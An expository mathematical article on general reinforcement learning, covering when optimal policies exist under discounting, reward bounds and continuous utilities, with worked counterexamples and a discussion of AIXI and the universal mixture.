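# When optimal policies exist and how computable they are: discounting, reward bounds and AIXI

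## Agents, environments, rewards and the meaning of an optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most of the field assumes that the latest observation contains everything that matters for the next decision. General reinforcement learning drops this assumption. The environment may respond to actions taken a thousand steps earlier, most of the environment's workings may be hidden from the agent, and some mistakes may be permanent. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent for this setting that has unlimited computing power and does not initially know which environment it is in.

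Theorists ask whether such agents have a best way of acting and, if so, whether a program could find or approximate it. Both answers depend on seemingly minor choices, especially how much later rewards count.

### Histories, policies and environments

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, made up of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The history is the finite record of actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

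A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories the policy would never produce. Some definitions let a policy give probabilities over actions, but against a fixed environment this cannot raise the best achievable result, since the value of a random choice is an average of the values of its options. An environment, usually written ν, gives a probability for each percept after every history and next action, and these probabilities must not depend on the agent's later actions. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and percepts.

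From here on, unless stated otherwise, the sets of actions and percepts are finite and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even with these limits, there are many policies. With two actions and two percepts, there is one possible history before the first action, four before the second and sixteen before the third. A deterministic policy for the first three actions must therefore choose an action for each of 21 histories, so there are 2^21, or about two million, such policies. Over unlimited time there are infinitely many policies, and an infinite set of numbers, such as the policies' values, need not have a largest member.

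The setup also places the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for real-world agents, whose computation is part of the world they act on.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. The observation is then called the state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, repeats the standard result that a discounted MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step.

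Outside MDPs, a policy that depends only on the last observation can fail badly. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at the first step, each with probability 1/2, nine blank observations follow, and the agent then has to choose between a left and a right door. The left door gives reward 1 if the lamp was red, and the right door gives reward 1 if it was green. A policy that may use the whole history can choose the rewarded door every time. A policy that depends only on the last observation, which is blank, chooses it with probability 1/2.

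Treating the entire history as the state makes any problem Markov, as the same survey notes. But then no state ever occurs twice, whereas the usual learning algorithms for MDPs, according to Leike, rely on visiting every state many times.

### Weighing rewards over time

An agent that runs forever may collect an infinite total, and infinite totals are useless for comparing policies. The standard remedy is a discount function, a sequence of nonnegative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on, one for the reward at each time step. The weights are summable if their total is finite. Γ_t stands for the sum of the weights from step t onward, that is, for all the weight still to come. The value of a policy π after a history h that leads up to step t is the expected weighted reward from then on, divided by the remaining weight:

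V(π, h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t·r_t + γ_(t+1)·r_(t+1) + γ_(t+2)·r_(t+2) + … | h ]

If no weight remains (Γ_t = 0), the value is 0 by convention. Dividing by Γ_t keeps values between 0 and 1 and stops them from shrinking merely because time has passed.

Take the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights add up to 1, so Γ_1 = 1. Only the odd steps pay:

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = (1/2) / (1 − 1/4) = 2/3

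One step later the rewards ahead are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The weighted sum is now 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 1/6, the remaining weight is Γ_2 = 1/2, and the value is 1/3. The earlier value equals the weighted immediate reward plus the remaining weight times the next value: 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3. This relation is the Bellman equation, and it holds for every policy in every environment of the kind considered so far. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the alternating sequence to show that a value can oscillate forever. With geometric weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, the value alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), although the long-run average reward is 1/2.

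Discounting acts as a soft limit on how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon at step t, for a tolerance ε, is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε. Those k steps hold all but at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. For geometric weights with factor γ, the ratio is γ^k, so the effective horizon is the same at every step. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps, since 0.9^43 is about 0.0108 and 0.9^44 is about 0.0097.

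With other discount weights, the agent can look further ahead as it ages. If γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), then Γ_t = 1/t, and the effective horizon at ε = 0.01 is 99t steps, which is 99 steps at t = 1 and 99,000 at t = 1,000.

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything beyond the effective horizon changes the value by at most ε. Two policies that agree up to the effective horizon after a given history also differ in value at that history by at most ε. In the example with factor 0.9, a planner that looks 44 steps ahead misjudges the value of any policy by at most 0.01. This guarantee covers only discounted value, which a payoff beyond the horizon barely affects. Hutter remarks that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses the same value and the same kind of effective horizon, first for geometric weights and then,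 in an appendix, for general ones.

### Optimal value and optimal policy

The optimal value after a history h is the supremum of the values of all policies there, V⋆(h) = sup V(π, h). The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It need not belong to the set: the numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have supremum 1, but 1 is not among them. An optimal policy is a policy whose value equals V⋆(h) after every history h. Defining the optimal value as a supremum avoids assuming that any policy achieves it, and separates three questions that people often treat as one when they talk about "the best policy".

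Every policy has a value if rewards are bounded and the weights on them have a finite sum. If all rewards count equally and the reward is 1 at every step, the sum grows without limit. Using the long-run average reward instead does not always solve the problem, because the average can oscillate without reaching a limit.

The supremum of policy values can be infinite even when every policy has a finite value. Suppose the agent can wait, and the first time it stops waiting, at step t, it receives a reward of 4^t once and nothing afterwards. If the reward at step t has weight 1/2^t, stopping at step t is worth 2^t, which is finite but less than the value of stopping one step later. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) also warns that an optimal policy may not exist when utility has no upper bound.

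There may be no policy that attains the supremum, even when all rewards are below 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example without discounting. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The first time it takes action 1, at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, and all its other rewards are 0. Taking action 1 for the first time at step 2 yields 1/2, at step 3 yields 2/3, and at step 100 yields 0.99. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, because waiting one more step always yields more and waiting forever yields 0.

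Adding the weights 1/2^t removes the difficulty. Acting at step t is then worth (1/2^t)(1 − 1/t), which is 0 at step 1, 1/8 at step 2, 1/12 at step 3, and smaller after that, so the optimal policy acts at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, find the same pattern with a reward of (t+1)/(t+2) and geometric weights. The next section proves that summable weights, bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and percepts together guarantee an optimal policy in every environment.

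*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an optimal policy depending only on the current state exists as long as transitions and rewards are Markovian and do not change over time. The waiting example shows that this statement needs a further condition on how rewards are weighted, on the number of states, or on both. If the observation in the waiting problem includes the step number and whether the agent has already taken action 1, the problem becomes an MDP of this kind with infinitely many states, but it still has no optimal policy.

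An optimal policy need not be unique. Two actions may have exactly the same optimal value, and then the choice between them does not affect the reward. Such ties are harmless here, but they cause problems when a program has to detect them.

When no optimal policy exists, or one exists but cannot be computed, the natural alternative is a policy that is nearly optimal. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimal value after every history. The condition covers every history because a policy can be nearly optimal at the start and far from optimal later. Suppose one action always gives reward 1 and the other always gives reward 0, with weights 1/2^t, and a policy takes the good action for ten steps and the bad one from then on. Its value at the start is 1 − 1/1024, within 0.001 of the optimum, but at step 11 its value is 0 while the optimal value is 1.

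A policy's value at the start limits how far it can fall short of optimal later. Let P(h) be the probability that a policy π reaches the history h, which leads up to step t. If π is changed only after h, so that it acts optimally from there, its value at the start rises by P(h) · (Γ_t/Γ_1) · [V⋆(h) − V(π, h)]. This rise cannot exceed the shortfall of π at the start, which is the gap between the optimal value and the value of π. So if the shortfall at the start is zero, it is also zero after every history that π reaches with positive probability and for which Γ_t > 0. If the shortfall at the start is a small ε > 0, the shortfall after h can be as large as ε·Γ_1/(P(h)·Γ_t), which is no restriction once h is unlikely enough or late enough. A claim that an agent is "nearly optimal" therefore means little until one knows whether it also covers later histories.

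### The universal mixture and AIXI

AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it uses a weighted average of all lower semicomputable environments. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce a rising sequence of estimates that converges to it, even if the program cannot bound the remaining error. These environments include semimeasures, which can give the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1. For example, after some history and action, a semimeasure might give probability 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to another, leaving 0.2 for the possibility that no percept comes and the sequence stops.

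The class has to include environments that may stop. A program can approximate the average only if it can list the candidates, and Wyeth and Hutter explain that no algorithm can determine which programs on the list compute full probability measures. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) trace this obstacle to the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will ever finish. They interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies.

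The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of all these environments. It assigns to a sequence of percepts, given the actions, the probability

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w_ν · ν(percepts | actions)

where the sum runs over every ν in the class and the weights w_ν are positive and add up to at most 1. The usual choice is w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with 1/1024 of the weight.

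The agent then updates each environment's weight in proportion to the probability that environment gave to what happened. Suppose the environment with the longer description predicted each of the last ten percepts with certainty and the one with the shorter description gave each of them probability 1/2. After these ten percepts, the two have equal weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem that justifies this kind of learning, which goes back to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. Under this theorem, if the true source is one of the candidates, the mixture's predictions almost surely converge to the true ones.

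The theorem covers less than it may seem to when applied to an agent, because the agent's actions affect the percepts it learns from. Leike shows that the mixture's value estimates become correct for the policy the agent follows, but the agent may not learn the results of actions it never takes.

AINU, AIMU and AIXI are optimal policies that differ only in the environment for which they are optimal. AINU is optimal for a given lower semicomputable environment ν. AIMU is optimal for an environment μ that is a true probability measure, so the environment never stops. AIXI is optimal for the universal mixture ξ. Several policies can tie for optimal in the same environment, so none of these names refers to a unique policy. AIXI also depends on the universal computer that fixes the weights in ξ.

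AIXI's optimality is relative to ξ. For example, a mixture might contain only two environments, with equal weight. In one, a first action of "left" leads to reward 1 forever and "right" to reward 0 forever; in the other, the two are reversed. The optimal value is 1 in each environment, but no policy can get more than 1/2 in the mixture, and an agent that is optimal for the mixture receives no reward in one of the two. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. Leike adds that the prior can be bad, and that some choices of universal computer make the agent misbehave drastically.

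Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, observe that ξ is a lower semicomputable environment, so AIXI is a special case of AINU. It is not a special case of AIMU, because ξ may stop, and environments that may stop have two definitions of value that need not agree. Because AIXI is a special case of AINU, any upper bound on the difficulty of computing AINU also applies to AIXI. A proof that AINU is hard to compute for some particular ν does not carry over, because that ν need not be ξ.

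## Summable discounts and the proof that an optimal policy exists

AIXI is by definition an optimal policy for the universal mixture, so the name refers to something only if the mixture has an optimal policy. The general result that settles this comes from the 2011 preprint by Lattimore and Hutter. A revised version appeared in the journal Theoretical Computer Science as *General time consistent discounting* (2014). For summable weights the theorem is short:

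If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights are summable, then every environment has a deterministic optimal policy.

The preprint and the revision also allow weights with an infinite total if the environment meets a further condition. They state that condition differently, and the preprint's version is too weak.

### The proof

The theorem extends the fact from calculus that a continuous function on the closed interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum. On the open interval, which leaves out the endpoints, a continuous function may approach its supremum without reaching it, as f(x) = x does. The closed interval is compact, meaning that every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the interval. Lattimore and Hutter show that the deterministic policies also form a compact set and that value is a continuous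 function on it.

The proof needs a distance between policies. Lattimore and Hutter define it as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which the two policies give different actions for some history. Policies that first differ at step 5 are about 0.0067 apart. A sequence of policies converges to π if, for every step m, all but finitely many of them agree with π on every history up to step m.

Every infinite sequence of deterministic policies has a subsequence that converges to a deterministic policy. There is one history before the first action and there are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence start with the same action. There are finitely many histories before the second action, and hence finitely many rules for choosing it, so infinitely many of these policies also share a rule for the second action. The same argument applies at every later step. Together, the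 shared rules give an action for every finite history, so they define a policy. Taking one policy from each stage, each later in the sequence than the last, gives a subsequence that converges to it.

This step of the proof uses the premise that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, so only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the first t steps. Leike gives the same reason for the premise.

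The next step concerns value. Fix a history h that leads up to step t, and count rewards only until just before some later step m:

V_m(π, h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t·r_t + … + γ_(m−1)·r_(m−1) | h ]

Two policies that agree at every step before m have the same truncated value, because percept probabilities do not depend on later actions. So the truncated value is continuous for any choice of weights.

The truncation leaves out the expected weighted reward from step m onward. Since no reward is below 0 or above 1, this remainder satisfies

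0 ≤ V(π, h) − V_m(π, h) ≤ Γ_m/Γ_t

Here the proof uses both summability and the fact that rewards are bounded, since Γ_m shrinks to zero as m grows only if the weights have a finite total. The bound does not depend on π, so one cut-off step m works for all policies, and two policies that agree before step m have values at h within Γ_m/Γ_t of each other. With weights 1/2^t, for example, two policies that agree for the first ten steps differ in value at the start by at most 1/1024.

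It remains to show that some policy attains the optimal value V⋆(h). Some sequence of policies has values at h that converge to V⋆(h), and by compactness a subsequence of these policies converges to a policy π. For every m, the policies far along in the subsequence agree with π before step m, so their values at h are within Γ_m/Γ_t of V(π, h). Since those values converge to V⋆(h), V(π, h) is also within Γ_m/Γ_t of V⋆(h). This bound goes to 0 as m grows, so V(π, h) = V⋆(h).

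### From one history to all of them

Lattimore and Hutter's proof gives a policy that is best from the start of the interaction. An optimal policy, as defined earlier, must attain the optimal value after every history, including histories it would never produce itself. The argument above gives a best policy for each history, but these policies may differ.

A single policy can be assembled from them. After each history h, let π⋆ take the action that some best policy for h takes there. Write D(h) for the shortfall V⋆(h) − V(π⋆, h). The best policy for h takes the same action as π⋆ at h, and from the next history onward it can earn at most the optimal value. Comparing the Bellman equations of the two policies gives

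D(h) ≤ (Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t) · E[ D(h′) ]

where h′ is the history one step later. Applying this inequality again at h′, and so on up to step m, multiplies the ratios together. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves D(h) ≤ Γ_m/Γ_t, because no shortfall exceeds 1. Letting m grow gives D(h) = 0, so π⋆ is optimal after every history. (If no weight remains after h, every policy has value 0 there and nothing needs proof.)

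This last step also works without compactness. Any policy takes some action at h and then earns at most the optimal value from the next history, so V⋆(h) is at most the largest value that an action can achieve in this way. If π⋆ always takes an action that achieves this largest value, the same inequality follows and π⋆ is optimal. This argument needs a finite action set so that a largest value exists, but it allows countably many percepts, so the compactness proof assumes finitely many percepts only for convenience. A finite action set, or something that replaces it, is needed because if a single choice offers the actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n gives reward 1 − 1/n, no action is best, however the agent discounts.

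Lattimore and Hutter remark that without finite sets one would have to settle for ε-optimal policies. These always exist when the weights are summable and the rewards are bounded. Suppose that at each step k the agent takes an action whose value, with optimal behaviour afterwards, is within ε/2^k of the supremum over actions. Then its total loss from any history onward is at most ε.

The usual proof that a Markov decision process has an optimal policy works by contraction. In *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021) checked such a proof with the proof assistant Isabelle, for processes with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. The proof uses Banach's fixed point theorem. Each planning step shrinks any error in the estimated values by the factor γ, so repeated steps converge to a single set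 of values, and a policy that is greedy for those values is optimal. The proof doesn't need a separate assumption that rewards are bounded, because finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many rewards.

For general weights, the corresponding factor at step t is Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t. With geometric weights it equals γ at every step. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) it equals t/(t+1), which approaches 1, so no single bound below 1 holds for all steps. However, the product of the factors from step 1 to step m is 1/(m+1), which goes to zero. Summability guarantees that this product goes to zero for any choice of weights, as long as Γ_t is positive at every step.

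Leike also assumes that the discount function is computable, but he needs this only to ask how hard optimal policies are to compute. If the environment never stops, rewards could lie between any fixed bounds instead of 0 and 1, because shifting and rescaling all rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Unbounded rewards raise separate difficulties. The proof also covers environments that may stop, if value counts every reward received before the stop, because missing probability can only make the remainder after step m smaller. The universal mixture therefore has an optimal policy under that definition of value.

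### Waiting without discounting

If every weight is 1, an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite total, and so does one that gives 1/2 at every step. When one action leads to the first environment and another leads to the second, both actions have infinite value, so the sum doesn't distinguish them even though the first gives more reward at every step.

An optimal policy can fail to exist even when total rewards are finite, as the waiting environment from the previous section shows. At each step the agent can wait and receive no reward, or stop. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, stopping at step t gives a single reward of t/(t+1), and all later rewards are 0. (This is the earlier reward of (t+1)/(t+2), with steps counted from one instead of zero.) Every policy, including one that picks its stopping time at random, earns less than 1 in total. The supremum is 1,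 so no policy attains it.

This environment has infinitely many percepts, because the reward for stopping can be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, but the lack of an optimal policy does not depend on that. If stopping at step t instead gives reward 1 with probability t/(t+1) and 0 otherwise, the only rewards are 0 and 1. Every policy has the same expected total reward as before, so there is still no optimal policy.

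With geometric weights 0.9^t, stopping at steps 1 to 5 is worth 0.450, 0.540, 0.547, 0.525 and 0.492, to three decimals. (These are weighted rewards before division by Γ_1, which is 9 and does not affect the order.) The optimal policy stops at the third step. For a general factor γ, stopping one step later than t is better exactly when

γ · (t+1)² / (t·(t+2)) > 1, that is, when t + 1 < 1/√(1−γ)

For γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 3.16, so continuing is better than stopping at steps 1 and 2 but not at step 3. For γ = 0.99 it is exactly 10, so steps 9 and 10 tie. For γ = 0.9999, steps 99 and 100 tie.

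As γ approaches 1, the optimal stopping time grows without limit, so the optimal policies converge, in the distance defined above, to the policy that waits forever. Their undiscounted payoffs approach 1, but waiting forever earns 0. Undiscounted value is therefore not a continuous function of the policy, and the proof fails because it requires continuity.

### The condition for weights that are not summable

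Some environments cause no trouble even without discounting. One that pays nothing after step 100 is an example. Another ends with probability 1/10 after every step, whatever the agent does, because the chance of still being in it at step t then shrinks like 0.9^t. Lattimore and Hutter wanted a condition that admits such cases and still guarantees an optimal policy. In the preprint, the condition is that for every policy π,

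E[ value of π from step t onward ] → 0 as t → ∞

where the expectation is over the histories that π produces up to step t, and value is the weighted sum of future rewards without division by Γ_t, which may now be infinite. Summable weights satisfy it in every environment. For other weights it restricts the environment, and the preprint claims that under this restriction an optimal policy always exists.

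The undiscounted waiting environment is a counterexample, although the same preprint uses the discounted version to illustrate another point. A policy that stops at step 50 has no reward to come from step 51 onward, so its remaining value is 0 from then on. A policy that waits forever never collects any reward, so its remaining value is 0 at every step. Every policy either stops at some step or waits forever, and nothing after the first stop affects the reward, so every policy satisfies the preprint's condition. The environment also meets the preprint's other assumptions, which allow any reward between 0 and 1 that the history and the action determine, but it has no optimal policy. The theorem as stated is therefore false for weights that are not summable, though it remains true for summable ones.

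The error is in the appendix, in the lemma that value is continuous. The lemma bounds the difference in value between two policies that agree up to step t by the sum of what each expects to earn after step t. It then holds both policies fixed and applies the condition to each as t grows. But continuity at a policy π concerns all policies near π, and the nearby policy has to change as t grows. For example, let π be the policy that waits forever. The policy that stops at step t + 1 agrees with π up to step t and earns (t+1)/(t+2) afterwards. Each of these stopping policies has a remaining value that eventually drops to 0, but the remaining value at step t of the one that stops at step t + 1 tends to 1 as t grows.

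Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the manuscript of the journal article, strengthen the condition. It now reads

sup over all π of E[ value of π from step t onward ] → 0 as t → ∞

The only change is the supremum over policies inside the limit. The tail has to vanish uniformly, so that one step t is late enough for every policy. The continuity lemma then bounds the difference in value between two policies that agree up to step t by this supremum, and the rest of the proof still holds. For summable weights the supremum is at most Γ_t, which gives the same bound as the proof above. In the undiscounted waiting environment the supremum is 1 at every step, because some policies are still waiting for payoffs close to 1, so the revised condition correctly excludes it.

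Some environments have an optimal policy without meeting this restriction, although the manuscript calls it necessary to guarantee one. For example, if stopping in the waiting environment gave a reward of 1/2 whenever it happened, the best remaining value would stay at 1/2 instead of going to zero, yet stopping at once would be optimal. The uniform condition is sufficient, and a policy-by-policy condition cannot replace it in the general theorem.

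Both versions state that without their condition even ε-optimal policies may not exist. They do exist in the waiting environment, where an agent that waits until step 99, and stops at once if it is ever still waiting after that, is always within 0.01 of the supremum. Suppose instead that stopping at step t gives a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps and nothing after that. Every policy then has a finite total reward and a remaining value that eventually reaches 0, so the preprint's condition holds. But the totals have no upper bound, so the supremum is infinite and no policy comes within a finite distance of it. Limiting the total reward to, say, 1 excludes this environment but not the waiting environment.

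Lattimore and Hutter discuss omitting the discount and requiring environments to satisfy their condition instead. They call this elegant, since the environment can then encode preferences about timing that no fixed list of weights can, but they point out that a discount function lets the designer explicitly control how short-sighted the agent is. The counterexample shows a further drawback of omitting the discount. A designer can check whether a list of weights is summable without knowing anything about the environment. Checking the uniform condition requires knowing how much the best policy could still earn late in the interaction, and an agent meant for an unknown environment does not have that information.

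A similar discontinuity appears even in Markov decision processes with very few states. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state, and measures closeness by those probabilities. Suppose that in a single state, the agent can stay for reward 0 or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the process. If it leaves with probability p at each step, it collects 1 in total for every p above 0, because it eventually leaves. At p = 0 it collects nothing. With weights 0.9^t on the rewards, the value is instead 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is about 0.083 at p = 0.01 and 0.009 at p = 0.001, and falls smoothly to 0 as p does.

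In the processes that paper covers, such jumps can occur only at policies that give some action probability zero. When rewards are nonnegative, value is continuous at the optimal policies, and the supremum of value over policies that give every action positive probability equals the maximum over all policies. In the small example, every p above 0 is optimal and the jump occurs at the worst policy, whereas in the waiting environment it occurs at the policy that the increasingly good ones converge to. The waiting environment also needs infinitely many states, because the payoff must keep rising with the time spent waiting.

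### Continuous utility functions

The proof uses only the fact that the late part of the interaction has little effect on the value, uniformly over all policies, so the value need not be a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) build on this by replacing the discounted sum with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete history, and letting the agent maximise expected utility. Rewards are then unnecessary, and an optimal policy exists if u is continuous.

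The utility function u is continuous at an infinite history ω if, among all histories that share ω's first n steps, the lowest and highest utilities (strictly, the infimum and supremum) both converge to u(ω) as n grows. Someone who watches a long enough initial part of ω can then tell its utility as precisely as they like.

With finitely many actions and percepts, this requirement at each history gives a uniform bound. For a fixed δ > 0, we call an initial segment bad if the highest and lowest utilities among its continuations differ by at least δ. Every shorter beginning of a bad segment is also bad, because its continuations include all those of the longer segment. If there were bad segments of every length, they would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, and such a tree contains an infinite path. Along this path the gap would never fall below δ, which contradicts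 continuity there. So for every δ there is a length beyond which no segment is bad. This length replaces the cut-off step m, and the compactness argument applies again.

This also explains why a condition on each history works where a condition on each policy fails. Continuity at a history involves comparing it with all others that begin in the same way, including those that other policies would produce. The preprint's condition applies to each policy separately, without comparing it with nearby policies.

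The discounted sum satisfies the condition. Once the first n steps are fixed, later rewards can add between 0 and Γ_(n+1), so the highest and lowest possible utilities differ by at most Γ_(n+1), which goes to zero as n grows.

The undiscounted waiting payoff is discontinuous only at the history in which the agent waits forever, which has utility 0. If the agent ever stops, the utility is settled from then on, so u is continuous at that history. After any number n of waiting steps, the agent can still wait forever and get 0, or stop later for a payoff arbitrarily close to 1. The gap between the lowest utility and the least upper bound is therefore 1 for every n. Wyeth and Hutter cite the older existence theorem by its number in the preprint, but their argument relies on continuity directly, so the preprint's error does not affect it.

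An optimal policy exists even if only half of the continuity requirement holds, namely that the highest utility among the continuations of a prefix of ω converges to u(ω) as the prefix grows. Suppose, for example, that waiting forever has utility 2 and stopping at step t has utility t/(t+1). This u is not continuous, but waiting forever is optimal. However, a policy that waits a million steps and then stops gets less than 1, and waiting twice as long before stopping is hardly any better. The other half of the requirement, that the lowest utility among the continuations also converges to u(ω), ensures that agreeing with an optimal policy for long enough is nearly as good as following it forever.

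Even the weaker requirement is not always necessary. Let the utility u be 1 if the agent takes action 1 infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No finite part of a history affects u, so u is discontinuous everywhere, yet always taking action 1 is optimal. Long-run average reward is also unaffected by any finite number of initial rewards. The continuity theorem does not guarantee an optimal policy for such goals, and whether one exists depends on the environment.

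Wyeth and Hutter also assign utilities to histories that stop after finitely many steps, because the environments in AIXI's mixture may stop. Continuity then also requires that the utilities of finite histories approach u(ω) as the histories agree with ω for more and more steps. The discounted sum of the rewards received before the stop also meets this requirement, by the same bound.

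## Bounded and unbounded rewards

The existence proof can ignore all rewards after some late step only because no reward exceeds 1. If rewards were unbounded, a single late reward could outweigh everything before it, and two policies that agree for a million steps could have very different values.

### Changing the scale

The limits 0 and 1 are a convention. Suppose a designer replaces every reward r with c·r + d, where c is positive. If the environment is a true probability measure, a reward arrives at every step with certainty, so the constant d adds the same amount to every policy's total. Dividing by Γ_t gives each policy the new value c·V(π, h) + d, so the policies' ranking does not change. For example, c = 1/25 and d = 1/5 turn rewards between −5 and 20 into rewards between 0 and 1. Tolerances change with the scale, so a policy within 0.01 of optimal on the new scale is within 0.25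 on the old one.

Leike and Hutter allow c to be any real number, but a negative c turns the best policy into the worst. Leike's thesis corrects this by requiring c to be positive. If the environment can stop, only histories that continue receive the added d, so adding d can change which policy is best.

No positive affine map takes an unbounded range of rewards into the interval from 0 to 1. A curved map such as r/(1+r) does this for nonnegative rewards, but it changes the agent's goal. For example, a gamble with an even chance of a reward of 3 or 0 has an expected reward of 1.5, so the agent prefers it to a certain reward of 1. After the transformation, the gamble's expected reward is 3/8 and the certain reward becomes 1/2, so the agent prefers the certain reward.

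### Rewards that grow with time

Some growth is harmless. Let B_t be a limit on the size of the reward at step t. Comparisons between policies depend only on the products γ_t·r_t, so one can divide the reward at step t by B_t and multiply its weight by B_t without changing anything that matters. In the new problem every reward has size at most 1 and the weights are γ_t·B_t. The existence proof therefore works whenever

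γ_1·B_1 + γ_2·B_2 + γ_3·B_3 + … < ∞

With weights 1/2^t and rewards between 0 and t, the discounted total is at most 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. Two policies that agree for the first ten steps differ in value at the start by at most 12/1024, compared with 1/1024 when rewards stay below 1. Rewards up to 1.5^t also keep the total finite, with a maximum of 3. When discounting is slower, rewards must grow more slowly to keep the total finite. With weights 1/(t(t+1)), rewards up to √t have a finite total, but rewards up to t may not, because the terms 1/(t+1) have an infinite sum.

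A fixed finite set of percepts contains only finitely many rewards, so rewards can grow without bound only if the set of possible percepts changes from step to step. The compactness proof still works if each step has finitely many possible percepts. B_t may bound the expected size of the reward instead of the reward itself, as long as the bound holds for every policy. For example, a reward of 2^t that arrives at step t with probability 1/2^t grows without bound as t increases, but its expected size is always 1.

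Without this condition, an optimal policy may not exist. An example is the waiting environment with weights 1/2^t, where stopping at step t gives a single reward of 2^t·t/(t+1). The weight cancels the factor 2^t, so stopping at step t is worth t/(t+1), as in the undiscounted example, and again no policy attains the supremum of 1.

The result is worse in one respect than without discounting, because for any ε, no deterministic policy is ε-optimal after every history. Value after a history is divided by the remaining discount weight, which is 1/2^(t−1) at step t. An agent that stops at step t falls short of the optimal value by 2^(t−1)/(t+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, about 47 at step 10 and about 25,000 at step 20. An agent that never stops falls short by 2^(t−1) at step t. Randomising does not help, because the chance of stopping would have to shrink so quickly that an agent still waiting at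 a late step would probably never stop.

The same construction works for any limits B_t for which the sum above is infinite. After the agent stops at step t, the environment gives the largest allowed reward at each step until the weighted total reaches t/(t+1), reducing the last reward so that the total is exact. This takes finitely many steps because the largest allowed weighted rewards from step t onward add up to infinity. For example, with weights 1/(t(t+1)) and rewards up to t, an agent that stops at step 2 must receive a weighted total of 2/3. Full rewards at steps 2 and 3 contribute 1/3 + 1/4, and part of the reward at step 4 contributes the remaining 1/12. For finite action sets, every environment that respects the limits therefore has an optimal policy if and only if the growth condition holds.

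Values can also be infinite. In a version of the St. Petersburg game, the environment tosses a fair coin at every step and gives a reward of 4^t if the first tails comes at step t, which has probability 1/2^t. With discount weights 1/2^t, each step contributes 1/2^t · 1/2^t · 4^t = 1 to the expected total, so the total is infinite. If the agent can choose whether to play, every policy that plays with positive probability has infinite value, even if that probability is one in a million. These policies all count as optimal, but only because their values are all infinite. If the rewards alternate in sign, the contributions are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so their sum does not converge and the value is undefined.

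### Infinitely many actions

Bounded rewards do not guarantee a best action when there are infinitely many actions, as in the earlier example where action n has reward 1 − 1/n. If we add an action ∞ that is the limit of actions 1, 2, 3, … and has reward 1, the action set becomes compact, the reward is continuous, and action ∞ is best. Compactness alone is not enough, because if action ∞ has reward 0 instead, the reward is discontinuous there and there is again no best action.

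Leike mentions compact sets of actions and percepts as a possible extension of the existence theorem. With finitely many percepts, the extension holds if the action set is compact and the probability of each percept depends continuously on all the actions taken so far. The proof works back from a cut-off step m. The maximum of a continuous function over a compact set of actions is continuous in the earlier actions, so the truncated optimal value is continuous. The cut-off error is at most Γ_m/Γ_t whatever the actions, so the full optimal value is continuous too. A best action then exists after every history, and always taking one gives an optimal policy by the same argument as for finite sets.

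The percept probabilities must be continuous in the earlier actions as well as the current one. Suppose the agent first chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and sees a blank percept. At the next step it receives a reward of 1 with probability x, except that the probability is 0 if x = 1. At each step the percept probabilities are continuous in the current action, because the first percept is always blank and the second action has no effect. But there is no best first action, because the probability of reward approaches 1 as x approaches 1, then drops to 0 at x = 1.
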